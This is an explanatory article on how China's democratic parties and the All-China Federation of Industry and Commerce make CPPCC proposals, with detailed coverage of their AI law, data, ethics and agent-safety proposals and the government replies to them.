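# Proposals on AI governance and safety by China's democratic parties and the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce

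## Who submits group proposals and how they are handled

Besides the ruling Communist Party, China has eight legal political parties, which officials call the democratic parties (民主党派). Together with the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, which represents private business, they advise the government through the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top political advisory body. One of the main ways they do this is by submitting proposals (*ti'an*, 提案), which are written recommendations. A party or the Federation can submit a group proposal in its own name, and individual CPPCC members can submit member proposals. Both kinds cover almost every field of policy, including, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Once the CPPCC has accepted a proposal, a government or Communist Party department must reply to it but doesn't have to agree with it.

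### The CPPCC and its powers

The CPPCC has a National Committee in Beijing and local committees below it. The National Committee meets in full every March, alongside the legislature, the National People's Congress. Chinese media call the two meetings the Two Sessions, and the provinces hold their own earlier in the year.

The CPPCC's *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English version of the 2018 text, gives the committees three functions. Political consultation means discussing major policies before and during their implementation. Democratic oversight means commenting on and criticising how officials apply laws and policies. Participation in the deliberation of state affairs covers research and suggestions. The CPPCC amended its charter in March 2023, as Xinhua reported in *China releases amended charter of political advisory body* (2023), but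 China Daily's *Fact box* (2024) still lists the same three.

The CPPCC cannot pass or block a law, approve a budget or order a ministry to act. It stood in for a legislature from 1949 until 1954, when the National People's Congress opened and took over decision-making. The CPPCC then became a consultative body without legal powers. Takahashi (高橋) traces this change in *中国における政治協商会議と民主諸党派*, a study of the CPPCC and the democratic parties, and argues that the parties lost their political weight with it, earlier and more gradually than accounts centred on the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 suggest. The official provincial gazetteer *陕西省志·政治协商会议志*, compiled by Shaanxi's gazetteer commission (陕西省地方志编纂委员会), places the CPPCC outside the system of organs of state power.

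Members of the National Committee are nominated, not elected, and come from 34 parties and sectors, as iChongqing explained in *CPPCC members submit proposals* (2022). The Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which manages relations with groups outside the Party, can veto the choice of members and the committees' budgets.

### The eight parties and the Federation

The democratic parties accept the leadership of the Communist Party, do not compete with it for power, and hold seats in state bodies on those terms. The Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, for instance, describes itself as a "participating party" (参政党) in its charter, *中国国民党革命委员会章程* (2012). Left-wing members of the Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that then governed China, founded the committee on 1 January 1948. All eight democratic parties were founded before the People's Republic.

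Each recruits mainly from a particular profession or community, though the fields overlap a good deal.

| Party | Chinese name | Main recruits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang | 中国国民党革命委员会 (民革) | People with links to the old Kuomintang or to Taiwan; specialists in law and rural affairs |
| China Democratic League | 中国民主同盟 (民盟) | Academics and professionals in education, culture and science |
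| China National Democratic Construction Association | 中国民主建国会 (民建) | Business people and economists |
| China Association for Promoting Democracy | 中国民主促进会 (民进) | Teachers, and people in culture and publishing |
| Chinese Peasants' and Workers' Democratic Party | 中国农工民主党 (农工党) | Doctors and others in health care, despite the name |
| China Zhi Gong Party | 中国致公党 (致公党) | Returned overseas Chinese, their relatives, and others with ties abroad |
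| Jiusan Society | 九三学社 | Scientists and engineers |
| Taiwan Democratic Self-Government League | 台湾民主自治同盟 (台盟) | People of Taiwanese origin living on the mainland |

The democratic parties are small by Chinese standards. The largest, the China Democratic League, had 356,900 members in 2023, compared with roughly 100 million in the Communist Party. A central committee leads each democratic party nationally, with provincial committees below it. The central committee submits proposals to the National Committee of the CPPCC, and each provincial committee submits proposals to the CPPCC committee of its own province.

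The Federation (中华全国工商业联合会, or 全国工商联 for short) is a national chamber of commerce for private companies and their owners, not a party. Like the parties, it is under Communist Party leadership. It takes part in the CPPCC as a body and has provincial federations. Officials usually group its proposals with those of the parties, and the published statistics combine them.

### From topic to finished text

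The CPPCC tries to steer the choice of topics for group proposals. The National Committee's Committee on Proposals, which runs the whole process, publishes lists of reference topics and holds briefings on the government's current concerns. In 2025 it also held sessions on what the parties needed for their proposal work and took its members to visit the parties' central committees, according to the CPPCC's *2025 highlights* (2026).

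Provincial committees do something similar. In October 2026, Yunnan's CPPCC committee asked the public for topics, each limited to one narrow issue, as Wang Yun (王, 2026) reported in *省政协面向社会各界公开征集提案参考选题*. It ruled out petitions and lawsuits, personnel appointments, anything involving state or commercial secrets or personal privacy, and the private demands of a person or organisation. These rules leave most of AI policy open but would exclude, for example, a single company's complaint about a regulator.

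The next step is field research. In Zeng's (曾) newspaper article *建诤言 出实招 聚共识*, Yang Bing, who heads the Committee on Proposals' office, says the 2023 revision of the rules better reflected the principles that no proposal should be made without research and that quality matters more than number. The article includes a photograph of a possible example of such research, a visit to the AI company SenseTime in Shanghai by Lai Mingyong, chair of the Hunan provincial committee of the China National Democratic Construction Association. The caption does not link the visit to any particular proposal.

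Party staff draft the proposal with committees of members who know the subject. In a party of scientists or doctors, those members may be among the country's specialists. Provincial committees often send their own research to the central committee, which may base a national proposal on it. The leadership then approves the text, because it will be submitted in the name of the whole body. The approved text represents the body's position rather than the drafters' own opinion. This distinction matters for attribution because the chair of a party or of a provincial federation is often also a CPPCC member and can sign a separate proposal that commits nobody else.

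### Examination, assignment and reply

The National Committee's regulations on proposal work (提案工作条例) govern how proposals are submitted and handled. The National Committee revised them in November 2023, and its Standing Committee adopted a further revision in August 2025. Local committees write their own versions based on the national regulations. *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), from Guizhou's CPPCC committee (贵州省政协), gives the right to submit proposals to individual members, the parties and people's organisations that take part in the CPPCC, the committee's special committees and sectors, and the groups into which members divide during a plenary session. At the national level, the same kinds of bodies submit collective proposals.

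The National Committee has accepted proposals only online since 2023. The deadline falls during the March session, but the Committee on Proposals also examines proposals that arrive during the rest of the year.

After examining a proposal, the committee may file it (*li'an*, 立案), which means accepting it and sending it to a department for an answer. It may instead merge the proposal with a similar one, or downgrade it to a comment, which passes on the content without the status of a proposal. The distinction matters in practice because, under Guizhou's rules, the duty to reply in writing applies to filed proposals.

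Proposals are assigned soon after the session. In 2025 the National Committee met on 25 March to discuss handling that year's proposals, according to Xinhua's *Meeting on handling proposals from annual political advisory session held in Beijing* (2025). Most proposals go to ministries and other departments under the State Council, China's cabinet. Those departments handled 4,868 in 2025, or 97.3 per cent of the total, and finished all of them on schedule, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026). A party that submits in March can therefore generally expect an answer before the next session. CGTN describes all of these as proposals from members, but the figures must include group proposals too, because the implied total of about 5,000 is well above the 4,578 member proposals filed after the 2025 session. English-language reports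 often fail to distinguish the two.

New rules that Shanghai issued in June 2026 formally make the head of each handling department the person first responsible for its replies, with a deputy and a specific office assigned to the work. The city government's general office (上海市人民政府办公厅), which set out the rules in *上海市人民政府办理市人大代表建议和市政协提案办法* (2026), coordinates the work and assesses the results. Departments are also supposed to talk to the proposer before replying. Shi Guilu, a businessman and CPPCC member, told Zeng that officials from the legislature's legal affairs commission had contacted him about his proposal for a law on barrier-free environments and explained the work already under way. The law passed in June 2023. The case shows the consultation working, but also how hard it is to credit a proposal with a result, because the drafting had begun before the officials called.

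A small number of proposals get extra attention as priority proposals (重点提案). The Chairperson's Council, made up of the National Committee's top leaders, decides the list, and its members lead the supervision of some of the work. In 2023, 22 members led the supervision of 31 of the 72 priority topics. Supervision can mean a research trip or a visit to the ministry concerned. China Daily's *AI proposal spotlighted in Zheng Jianbang's visit to MOST* (2020) reports that in late 2020 Zheng, then a vice-chair of the National Committee, led a visit to the Ministry of Science and Technology to check progress on an AI proposal.

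The CPPCC committee of Guangzhou's Tianhe district (天河区政协) set out how it selects key proposals in *中国人民政治协商会议广州市天河区委员会重点提案的遴选、办理和督办暂行办法* (2022). Each democratic party, whatever its size, and each special committee may nominate one of its own filed proposals within 20 working days of the plenary session. Groups of members at the session also recommend a fifth of the filed proposals they deal with. The district's proposals committee then makes a shortlist twice as long as the final list of 10 to 12. The district's Party secretary and district head each personally supervise one or two.

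The yearly title of "outstanding proposal" is an award, separate from priority status. The Committee on Proposals chose 100 for 2025, about 2 per cent of those filed, and took account of recommendations from the departments that had handled them (CPPCC, 2026). A party that wants the title therefore has some reason to ask for things a ministry is willing to do.

### The March 2026 count

The National Committee received 5,865 proposals by the deadline of 8 p.m. on 5 March 2026. The Committee on Proposals broke these down in a report that the People's Daily (人民日报) printed as *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026).

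| Outcome of examination | Number | Share of those received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filed | 5,005 | 85.3% |
| Merged with another proposal | 451 | 7.7% |
| Turned into comments | 409 | 7.0% |
| Total received | 5,865 | 100% |

Of the 5,005 proposals filed, 4,502 were classed as member proposals and 503 as collective proposals. The official "collective" category includes proposals from the CPPCC's special committees, sectors and members' groups, as well as those from the democratic parties and the Federation.

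He Baoxiang, a vice-chair of the National Committee, told the same session that the CPPCC had filed 483 collective proposals since the March 2025 meeting, and that 347 of them came from the central committees of the parties and from the Federation. Those 347 made up 72 per cent of the collective proposals and about 7 per cent of all proposals filed, an average of nearly 39 for each of the nine bodies. The March 2026 report does not separate party and Federation proposals from other collective proposals, and its figures are not quite comparable with He's, which also cover proposals that arrived between sessions.

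The count does not list AI proposals separately either. The committee sorts filed proposals into five broad fields. In 2026 the largest was economic development, with 2,103 proposals, followed by social development, with 1,334. A proposal on AI could fall under either of these, or under culture or politics.

He also reported that departments had answered 99.9 per cent of the previous year's proposals, a figure that includes replies rejecting a proposal. In the same speech, he said proposals are by nature consultative suggestions.

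### Proposals and statements at consultative meetings

The parties also give advice in other ways, and press reports do not always distinguish between them. The Communist Party consults the democratic parties both directly and within the CPPCC, and its Central Committee (中共中央) treats these as two separate channels in *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (2022). Within the CPPCC, members also give speeches at the plenary session, write research reports and submit short reports on public opinion. According to the CPPCC, the Committee on Proposals turned good proposals into 450 such short reports in 2025, so the same material can appear in more than one form. Summing up members' work in September 2026, the National Committee's spokesman counted 3,214 attendances at consultative meetings separately from 3,905 submissions of proposals, speeches and other papers, as Wang Mingyu (王, 2026) reported in *全国政协将围绕“十五五”10项重点任务开展民主监督*.

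On 31 July 2026, the CPPCC's National Committee devoted one of its "biweekly consultative meetings" to "AI Plus", the national programme for spreading AI through the economy. Wang Huning, the CPPCC's chairman and a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, presided, and twelve members spoke. They called for better regulation, regular monitoring of risks with early warning, and wider international cooperation on AI governance. Officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) briefed the members and discussed the issues with them, according to the CPPCC (2026).

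Speaking at such a meeting may well be worth more to a member than submitting a proposal, because ministry officials are present. But the CPPCC's account presents the members' views collectively, without attributing them to individuals, and the remarks did not go through examination and filing as a proposal does. If a party leader calls for risk monitoring at such a meeting, that is a member's statement, and it becomes the party's proposal only if the party submits it as one.

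## What the parties and the Federation have asked for nationally

Two democratic parties made proposals on AI policy at a June 2026 meeting of the CPPCC National Committee's Standing Committee. Liu Jiaqiang, speaking for the central committee of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, asked for a dedicated AI law, a national platform for testing AI and monitoring its risks, and ethics review bodies inside major companies. He Zhimin, speaking for the central committee of the China Association for Promoting Democracy, focused on AI training data and the ownership of what AI produces. People's Daily printed shortened versions of both speeches in *全国政协十四届常委会第十七次会议大会发言摘编* (2026).

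These speeches are evidence of what the two parties wanted in mid-2026, but they are not proposals, so no department has to answer them. The speeches don't show whether either party also submitted a proposal with the same content.

They also don't show what the other six parties and the Federation have proposed. The China Democratic League, for example, spoke at the same meeting about Xinjiang's trade links with Central Asia and Europe, but its topic at one meeting doesn't indicate what it has proposed.

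### A national AI law

The Revolutionary Committee complains that governance lags behind AI's rapid development. It says China has begun to build a system that combines national strategy, law and practical experiments, and asks the state to press ahead with a dedicated AI law. The law would define how it fits with existing laws, the limits of each actor's responsibility, and the principles regulators should follow.

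Because a statute takes time to write and amend, the party wants supplementary rules issued promptly for the areas where the technology changes fastest. It also wants requirements tiered by how people use AI, so a model that helps a doctor choose a treatment would presumably face stricter rules than the same model recommending films. The speech does not propose a tier that would cover the most capable models whatever their use.

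Plans for a national AI law first became public in June 2023, but progress has been slow. The work report of the legislature's Standing Committee did not mention work on the law in 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #12*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. A year later the committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. *AI Safety in China #19* concluded that an overarching law appeared distant.

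The draft five-year plan of March 2026 called for refining AI regulations further but gave no details, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Three months later, the Revolutionary Committee was still asking the state to move the law forward.

In the autumn of 2026, lawyers were still debating what such a law should contain. On 4 November, Cao (曹, 2026) reported in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* on a seminar about AI and the law held by the Beijing committee of the China National Democratic Construction Association. Yu Fei, a vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, argued at the seminar for systematic legislation that would set basic principles, duties and rules on liability. Yu said that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear responsibilities make compliance more expensive for companies.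 The debate suggests, though only indirectly, that China had not yet passed such a law.

The seminar also covered who should pay when AI causes harm, a question the Revolutionary Committee's speech leaves open. Yu wanted each developer or user to be liable in proportion to what it did and how much control it had. Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, thought it was too early to treat AI as a legal person and preferred to treat it as an object, with product liability and different rules for different levels of risk.

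Neither view is the party's. Sima Hong, a vice-chair of the party's central committee and head of its Beijing committee, spoke more generally about balancing development with safety and about rules that don't keep pace with innovation. Sima also urged private entrepreneurs to research AI legislation, regulation and standards and offer advice. Their work could eventually inform a proposal, though Cao does not report one.

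### Training data and AI output

The China Association for Promoting Democracy dealt with AI as part of a wider argument about intellectual property. It wants the "relevant departments", which it does not name, to write guidelines on where training data may come from. The guidelines would cover collecting, cleaning, labelling and using the data. They would specify how open developers must be at each stage and set standards for the chain of authorisation, meaning the permissions that link the original owner of a work to the company that trains a model on it.

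Such a record could help a publisher find out whether a developer had used its books. How much it would help depends on who could see it, and the speech doesn't say whether developers would have to disclose their sources to the public, to rights holders or only to a regulator. It also doesn't say whether a developer may ever train on a copyrighted work without permission. The emphasis on authorisation suggests that the party expects developers to get permission normally, but the speech doesn't ask for a ban on unlicensed training.

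The party also wants clearer rules on when AI output qualifies for legal protection, who owns it and how to divide the benefits. It encourages copyright owners and AI companies to develop new kinds of licences and commercial partnerships. A licensing market would let the two sides settle payment themselves, although small authors might have little bargaining power against a large developer.

The Association for Promoting Democracy is more cautious than the Revolutionary Committee, which asked for a new statute. The Association wants the state to build on existing law, adding rules step by step as the technology and the market develop. The two approaches are compatible, since a general AI law could leave copyright to guidelines and existing legislation. Only the Association's speech covers training data and ownership, and neither party's published text addresses deepfakes or the labelling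 of synthetic content.

### Ethics review

The Revolutionary Committee wants the state to push major companies to set up independent ethics review bodies. The published text doesn't define "independent". It would allow a committee of employees who report to the chief executive, as well as one with outside members and the power to delay a product, which would be a much stronger check.

The government issued trial measures on AI ethics in April 2026, two months before the speech, so the speech cannot have prompted them. The timing also doesn't show that an earlier proposal prompted them, since ministries have their own reasons to regulate and several bodies may ask for the same thing. The party could have been asking for firmer implementation of the measures or for something stricter, but its published remarks don't mention the measures.

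Company self-regulation also had a recent precedent. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed an industry alliance's voluntary commitments to fund dedicated safety teams, test their systems for weaknesses, and allow more outside oversight. A think tank under the industry ministry asked them to report on implementation by March 2025, but Concordia AI noted that the commitments had no binding means of enforcement.

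The Revolutionary Committee wants to address weak enforcement partly through companies' reputations. It proposes that industry associations write standards, backed by a recognised certification system and public disclosure of companies that break trust. It would also add AI literacy to the national digital skills programme so that the public could participate more in governance. Losing a certificate might matter a great deal to a company that sells to hospitals or government offices, but it would matter little to a developer whose customers never look for one.

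### Safety testing and the meaning of "safety"

The Revolutionary Committee proposed a national technical platform for AI governance, the most concrete institution in either speech. It would combine safety testing, risk monitoring and algorithm filing, in which companies register their algorithms with the authorities. Local regulators would use its tools, so they would not need to build their own testing systems. The Revolutionary Committee also wants more front-line staff recruited into specialist posts and given regular training and guidance from higher levels.

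It is less clear what the platform would test for. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in AI policy it covers several different problems. Sometimes it refers to content, as in a generative AI standard that TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, finalised in February 2024. The standard lists risks such as discrimination, violations of individual rights and content that breaches "core socialist values". One of its tests takes at least 4,000 samples of training data and requires 96 per cent to comply. Another checks a model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, with a pass mark of 90 per cent. A model could pass both tests and still help an attacker break into a computer network.

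*Anquan* can also mean cybersecurity, or the use of AI to keep order. According to Concordia AI, several AI proposals at the 2024 Two Sessions treated *anquan* as information security or cybersecurity, and some asked for more investment in AI for cyber defence. Concordia AI does not attribute any of these proposals to a party or the Federation. The 2026 draft five-year plan promised to use AI more in "security governance", including early warning and command, The Star reported.

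"Safety" can also refer to the behaviour of advanced models. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards that included future work on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The plan also covered alignment (making a system act as people intend) and the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It proposed a guide to building safeguards against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

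The Revolutionary Committee's platform looks closer to everyday supervision than to work on severe risks. Algorithm filing and tools for local officials suit the oversight of products already in use, and the published speech doesn't mention loss of control, dangerous capabilities or help with biological weapons. The published text is shortened, however, and the full speech may have said more. A ministry could also include severe risks later, because "safety testing" is a broad term.

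Political sensitivity probably does not explain the omission, because senior officials had already raised such risks in public. In March 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for human control over AI and for systems whose behaviour people can better understand and predict. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, described unchecked international competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a likely but neglected danger. The following month the government's revised emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. A party asking for tests of loss of control could therefore have drawn on official language.

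### Support for industry

Both parties want rules that leave room for AI companies to grow. The Revolutionary Committee's one specific measure for giving equal weight to development and safety is to expand regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under supervision and with some room for error. It wants standardised versions in the national AI pilot zones, including those in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Sandboxes can also improve safety if regulators learn from failures before a product reaches the public. That depends on what companies must report and when officials can stop a trial, neither of which the published speech covers.

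The Association for Promoting Democracy wants to help companies mainly through patents and international rules. It asks for faster and more reliable patent examination in key industries, and for intellectual property rules that help Chinese AI, semiconductor and new energy companies expand abroad. It thinks countries will settle the international rules for these fields within a limited period, and wants China to gain experience early so that it can influence them.

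The China Zhi Gong Party spoke at the same meeting about finance for technology companies. It asked for more state and private money for young companies working on difficult technologies, a better market for high-yield bonds, and insurance to share the risks of early investment. AI start-ups could benefit from all of these, but the party did not single them out in the published speech.

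## Provincial proposals on AI and the replies they received

In May 2026, the Shaanxi provincial committee of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang called for rules on AI agents in a written statement, rather than a filed proposal, to a consultative meeting on "AI Plus" organised by Shaanxi's CPPCC committee. A Shaanxi newspaper printed the statement on 15 May in the third part of *专题协商会书面发言摘登* (2026), a digest of the written statements. Provincial departments responded at the meeting, and the newspaper's 6 May page has a heading for their responses.

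### Rules for AI agents in Shaanxi

The committee first complains that when an AI agent causes harm, nobody takes responsibility and the victim has nowhere to seek compensation. It wants policy or legislation to set out a layered liability system in which each party pays for the damage its own fault causes. The system would include a way to disclose vulnerabilities and recall faulty products. Victims would get a fast track for disputes at specialist bodies, and the province would explore small advance payments and public-interest lawsuits.

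The printed text doesn't define the layers, but they would presumably distinguish between the developer of a model, the company that builds an agent on it, and the user. Liability based on fault also leaves a gap, because it may be hard to show that anyone was at fault if an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction and deletes a customer's files. Advance payments could help with small losses, but somebody would have to fund them. National law governs most civil liability, so Shaanxi could not build the whole system alone.

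The second measure is technical. Developers would have to follow the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires, and switch off high-risk permissions by default. An agent that books travel, for example, would have no access to the payroll, so a mistake or an attack could do less damage. A record of the agent's actions would let investigators reconstruct what it did. The committee also wants special tests of open-source agents for backdoors, malicious code and data leaks.

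Third, the committee proposes a provincial register and whitelist for plug-ins, the add-ons that let an agent use other software. Companies would have to meet a "safe and trustworthy" standard to get industrial support, which would give the province some leverage without a new law. The measure is also meant to promote Shaanxi's own "safe and controllable" agents.

The last measure is public education. It would teach users to write structured prompts with a clear purpose and clear limits, and encourage companies to run agents on internal networks or in isolated test environments. Isolation is probably more useful, since a careful prompt does little against a malicious plug-in.

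### The texts printed alongside it

Most of the other statements promote AI. Over three issues in May, the newspaper printed 23 statements from the parties' provincial committees and the provincial Federation. Seventeen mainly concern developing AI or spreading its use, four are mainly about safety, ethics or supervision, and two deal largely with jobs.

On the same page as its rules for agents, the Revolutionary Committee's Shaanxi branch also proposed using AI to enrich tourism with digital copies of relics and virtual visits. The Jiusan Society proposed a digital version of the ceremony at the Yellow Emperor's mausoleum, with ritual texts written by AI. In the first part of the digest, the China Zhi Gong Party set a target of ten "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, within three years.

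Two of the four cautious texts came from the Jiusan Society. In one, the society proposed grading AI systems as high, medium or low risk according to where people use them, how widespread their effects are, how much harm they could do and how likely they are to become uncontrollable. Independent third parties would lead reviews of each system from approval to withdrawal. The proposal is clearer about the reviewers' independence than the Revolutionary Committee's national speech in June.

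In the second part of its other text, the Jiusan Society asked for a provincial ethics committee of technologists, lawyers, ethicists and industry representatives. It also asked for regular emergency drills covering deepfake fraud, data leaks and algorithms that run out of control. The China Democratic League wanted the provincial government to lead a joint body on AI supervision, with compliance reviews before companies use AI in important fields. Small companies would get free compliance advice and cheap safety tests at public expense.

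On jobs, the Zhi Gong Party asked the province to allow only sparing use of AI that mainly replaces ordinary workers, and only after strict trials. It also called for more AI in the defence industry. The Taiwan Democratic Self-Government League instead proposed monitoring the effects on employment and pay, retraining workers, and sharing the cost of social insurance among individuals, government and companies.

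Safety also comes up in texts that promote AI. In its statement on AI for heating and cooling, the provincial Federation asks for systems that switch smoothly to a backup when an algorithm behaves abnormally. A building manager could act on this request more easily than on a general call for ethical AI.

On 15 June, the newspaper printed a digest of actual proposals. The three from party committees again mainly promote AI. The Democratic League wanted generative AI to support new cultural businesses, and the last of its five points covers data security, algorithmic bias and AI "hallucinations" (false output). The Zhi Gong Party wanted subsidies tied to measured results. The Taiwan League complained that Shaanxi's AI industry was small and had few leading companies. Its proposal has the same four headings as one of its May statements. The Revolutionary Committee's rules for agents are not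 in the June digest, though the committee may have submitted them as a proposal.

### The central bank's reply in Shanxi

In 2023, the Shanxi committee of the China National Democratic Construction Association submitted a proposal on combining data security and AI in the province's financial system. The Taiyuan branch of China's central bank (中国人民银行太原中心支行) gave a detailed reply on 21 April in *关于省政协十三届一次会议经济建设类第0762号提案的答复* (2023). The reply also described the work of the provincial banking and insurance regulator.

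The bank restated the party's requests as four headings, which the table follows.

| Request, as the bank restated it | Answer | New or existing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for the industry in Shanxi | The branch had passed on national standards for personal financial information, data grading and data security, plus a 2022 guide to technology ethics in finance. The regulator was promoting the Data Security Law. | Existing rules |
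| A system of platforms for sharing information | Several Shanxi banks had joined a national platform for cybersecurity warnings. The central bank had built a national financial database and begun a data exchange platform. | Existing or already under way |
| A suitable environment for combining data security and AI | A national scheme for supervised trials had admitted a local bank's machine-learning project for green lending in October 2022. The regulator required tighter controls on facial recognition. | Existing schemes and supervision |
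| More investment in data security, AI and blockchain | The branch cited the national financial technology plan for 2022–2025 and a local bank's blockchain platform, begun in 2020. | Existing plan and project |

Every dated measure in the reply is from 2022 or earlier. The bank made promises only in the closing paragraph on next steps, and several were promises to continue existing work. For example, it wrote that the authorities would include data security in their supervisory ratings, although it had said earlier in the reply that the regulator was already doing so. The clearest commitment was to inspections of cross-border data, business partnerships, outsourcing and data sharing with outside bodies, but the bank gave no dates or numbers for them.

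The reply contains no new rule on AI. The bank promised only to keep guiding financial institutions in using AI, provided that data stayed secure. Still, the party received a fairly full account of the existing rules, the name of the official in charge and an invitation to comment if it was dissatisfied. The party could use these to write a narrower proposal the following year.

### Replies in Shanghai and Shantou

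Shanghai's reply to the Jiusan Society a year later was more forthcoming. The Society's Shanghai committee had asked for faster development of AI for science and engineering. The city's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) replied in *对市政协十四届二次会议第0104号提案的答复* (2024), marking the result "resolved or adopted" (解决采纳).

In part of its answer, the commission listed achievements such as a research institute for AI in science, which the city set up in 2023, and Shanghai's share of China's AI drug companies, which it put at more than half. But it admitted that the city could not yet combine and share scientific data well under a common policy. To address this, it promised rules that would make institutions responsible for managing, depositing and sharing their data, though it set no deadline.

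The commission also planned to explore artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities) that could pose new scientific questions. It didn't discuss any risks from such a system.

In Shantou, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, the local federation of industry and commerce asked for early planning of AI and smart manufacturing. The city's industry bureau (汕头市工业和信息化局) replied on 1 July 2026 in *关于市政协十四届五次会议第20260029号提案的答复*. The bureau reported that the city had 49 sizeable AI-related industrial companies with a combined output of 10.36 billion yuan. It said it would draw up maps of local industry and of investors to approach, and had begun studying an investment fund. It also hoped to develop three to five leading makers of AI toys. The reply covers only growth and investment, although toys that talk to children raise questions about privacy and content.

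The bureau marked this reply "class A", though much of it is about future work. Local governments commonly use A for matters resolved or suggestions adopted, and B for matters in progress or planned. *关于对汕头市政协十四届五次会议第20260252号提案的答复* (2026), the same bureau's class B reply to the city committee of the China Association for Promoting Democracy, lists measures already carried out, including a new AI toy innovation centre and 5 million yuan a year for AI toys. It also briefly mentions that the bureau was pressing companies to register their data security arrangements. The classes are therefore a poor guide to how much a department has done. In a separate reply on the toy industry, Shantou's authorities (汕头市政府) reported that draft local regulations on toys would encourage the use of AI.

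### What "resolved or adopted" means

The Shanghai label has a similar weakness. It combines two different outcomes, "resolved" and "adopted", and a department can use it without showing that the proposal changed its plans. In 2025, the science and economy commission of Pudong, a Shanghai district (上海市浦东新区科技和经济委员会), gave this label to two proposals on large AI models. *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (2025) is its reply to the district federation, and *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第044号提案的答复* (2025) is its reply to the Democratic League's district committee. The commission praised both proposals in nearly the same words, as broad in vision, well targeted and a very important reference, and told both bodies that it had "actively adopted" their ideas.

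The Shanghai government assesses how its departments handle proposals, which gives departments a reason to choose a favourable label. The label can still be accurate, because a department may agree with everything in a proposal if it was already planning the same thing.

Replies about AI risk are harder to find than replies about growth. In 2026, Shanghai's Putuo district published one on AI and security, but it answered a deputy to the district's people's congress, not a party or the CPPCC. The district's science commission (上海市普陀区科学技术委员会) marked the deputy's suggestion "resolved or adopted" in *对区十七届人大八次会议第034号代表建议的答复*. Much of the reply is about supporting security as an industry, with subsidies and laboratories for companies that protect AI agents.

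Putuo's data bureau (上海市普陀区数据局) sent the commission a contribution for its use. The bureau listed seven areas for research and trials, including the security of models and agents, content and ethics. It also suggested using AI models to control other models. The bureau promised to explore these areas but did not announce any binding requirements for developers.

### Evidence of influence

Official accounts present a high response rate as a sign that consultation works. CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025) links the proposals to "whole-process people's democracy", the official term for China's political system. China Daily's *How CPPCC proposals facilitate Chinese modernization* (2025) cites a member who promotes rural sport and culture, a village that has drawn visitors, and 85 consultative events in 2024. These accounts show activity, and perhaps some useful local projects, but a handling rate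 does not measure how often officials changed their minds.

China Observers' *Taking Consultation in China Seriously* questions the common criticism that the conferences are echo chambers for ideas the authorities have already settled on. Political scientists have looked for other functions. According to the Harvard-Yenching Institute, Yan Xiaojun of the University of Hong Kong used original records of a county-level conference's daily work to study how the institution contributes to regime stability. The title of Yan's *Regime inclusion and the resilience of authoritarianism* suggests that the argument centres on inclusion, or giving influential outsiders a place in the system. A conference could serve that purpose even if it rarely changed a policy.

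Research on how members are selected supports this. Felix Wiebrecht, a political scientist at the University of Liverpool, cites Sagild and Ahlers's *Honorary Intermediaries* (2019) for the finding that the authorities tightly control selection to ensure loyalty. Occupation also matters, because the authorities want members to project diversity and expertise.

The most direct evidence on replies comes from Wiebrecht (2024), in *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences*. He collected 5,446 proposals to Hainan's provincial conference from 2005 to 2019, with the government's replies, and drew a random sample of 2,473. Because one proposal can contain several requests, he split these into 9,589 suggestions. Three coders then scored the reply to each one:

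| Score | Type of reply |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | The government has acted since the proposal arrived, or explains how and when it will |
| 4 | Supportive, but in vague terms such as "strengthen" or "explore" |
| 3 | Neutral, with more research to come |
| 2 | Sympathetic, but unable to act for now, for example for lack of money |
| 1 | Rejected on substance |

Most replies scored 4, and far fewer scored 5. Most promises in the Shanxi and Shanghai replies would probably also score 4, because they set a direction but no timetable.

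Wiebrecht then used regression to see which proposals got better replies. A proposal with statistical evidence had about 25 per cent higher odds of a score of 5, and references to existing laws helped too. Quoting Party leaders generally made little difference. He also found little support for the idea that departments favour people outside the Communist Party to win them over. But members of the conference's leadership got better replies, with odds of a 5 about 50 per cent higher than those of ordinary members.

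These results suggest that researching a proposal well is worth the effort, which should help parties with many specialists. In 2017, for example, the Democratic League's Hainan committee surveyed teachers at private colleges and used the findings in a proposal about the teachers' working conditions. But Wiebrecht doesn't report separate results for party proposals, and academics' suggestions fared worse than those of government officials.

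The study measures what departments wrote, not what they later did, and it cannot distinguish departments persuaded by a proposal from those that already agreed with it. Wiebrecht chose Hainan because it was the only province whose conference made the replies available, so officials elsewhere may behave differently. Individual departments in Shanxi and Shanghai have also published a few replies, but these are not a random sample.

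*Filtering Representation*, an April 2026 conference paper, found through text analysis that proposals and elite priorities develop together and align with the regime's. When a party asks for a data platform and a ministry builds one, both may therefore be following the same national plan.

The record is sometimes detailed enough to trace a proposal's effect. Wiebrecht describes a 2017 proposal in which Chen Xuejun, a member of Guangzhou's CPPCC committee, asked the city to include disabled people in its family-based care services for the elderly. The committee brought together the disabled persons' federation and the civil affairs and finance bureaus. The civil affairs bureau then drafted a plan that included disabled people, and the other bodies approved it. A party claiming a similar effect for an AI proposal would need to show that a department changed its plans after receiving it.

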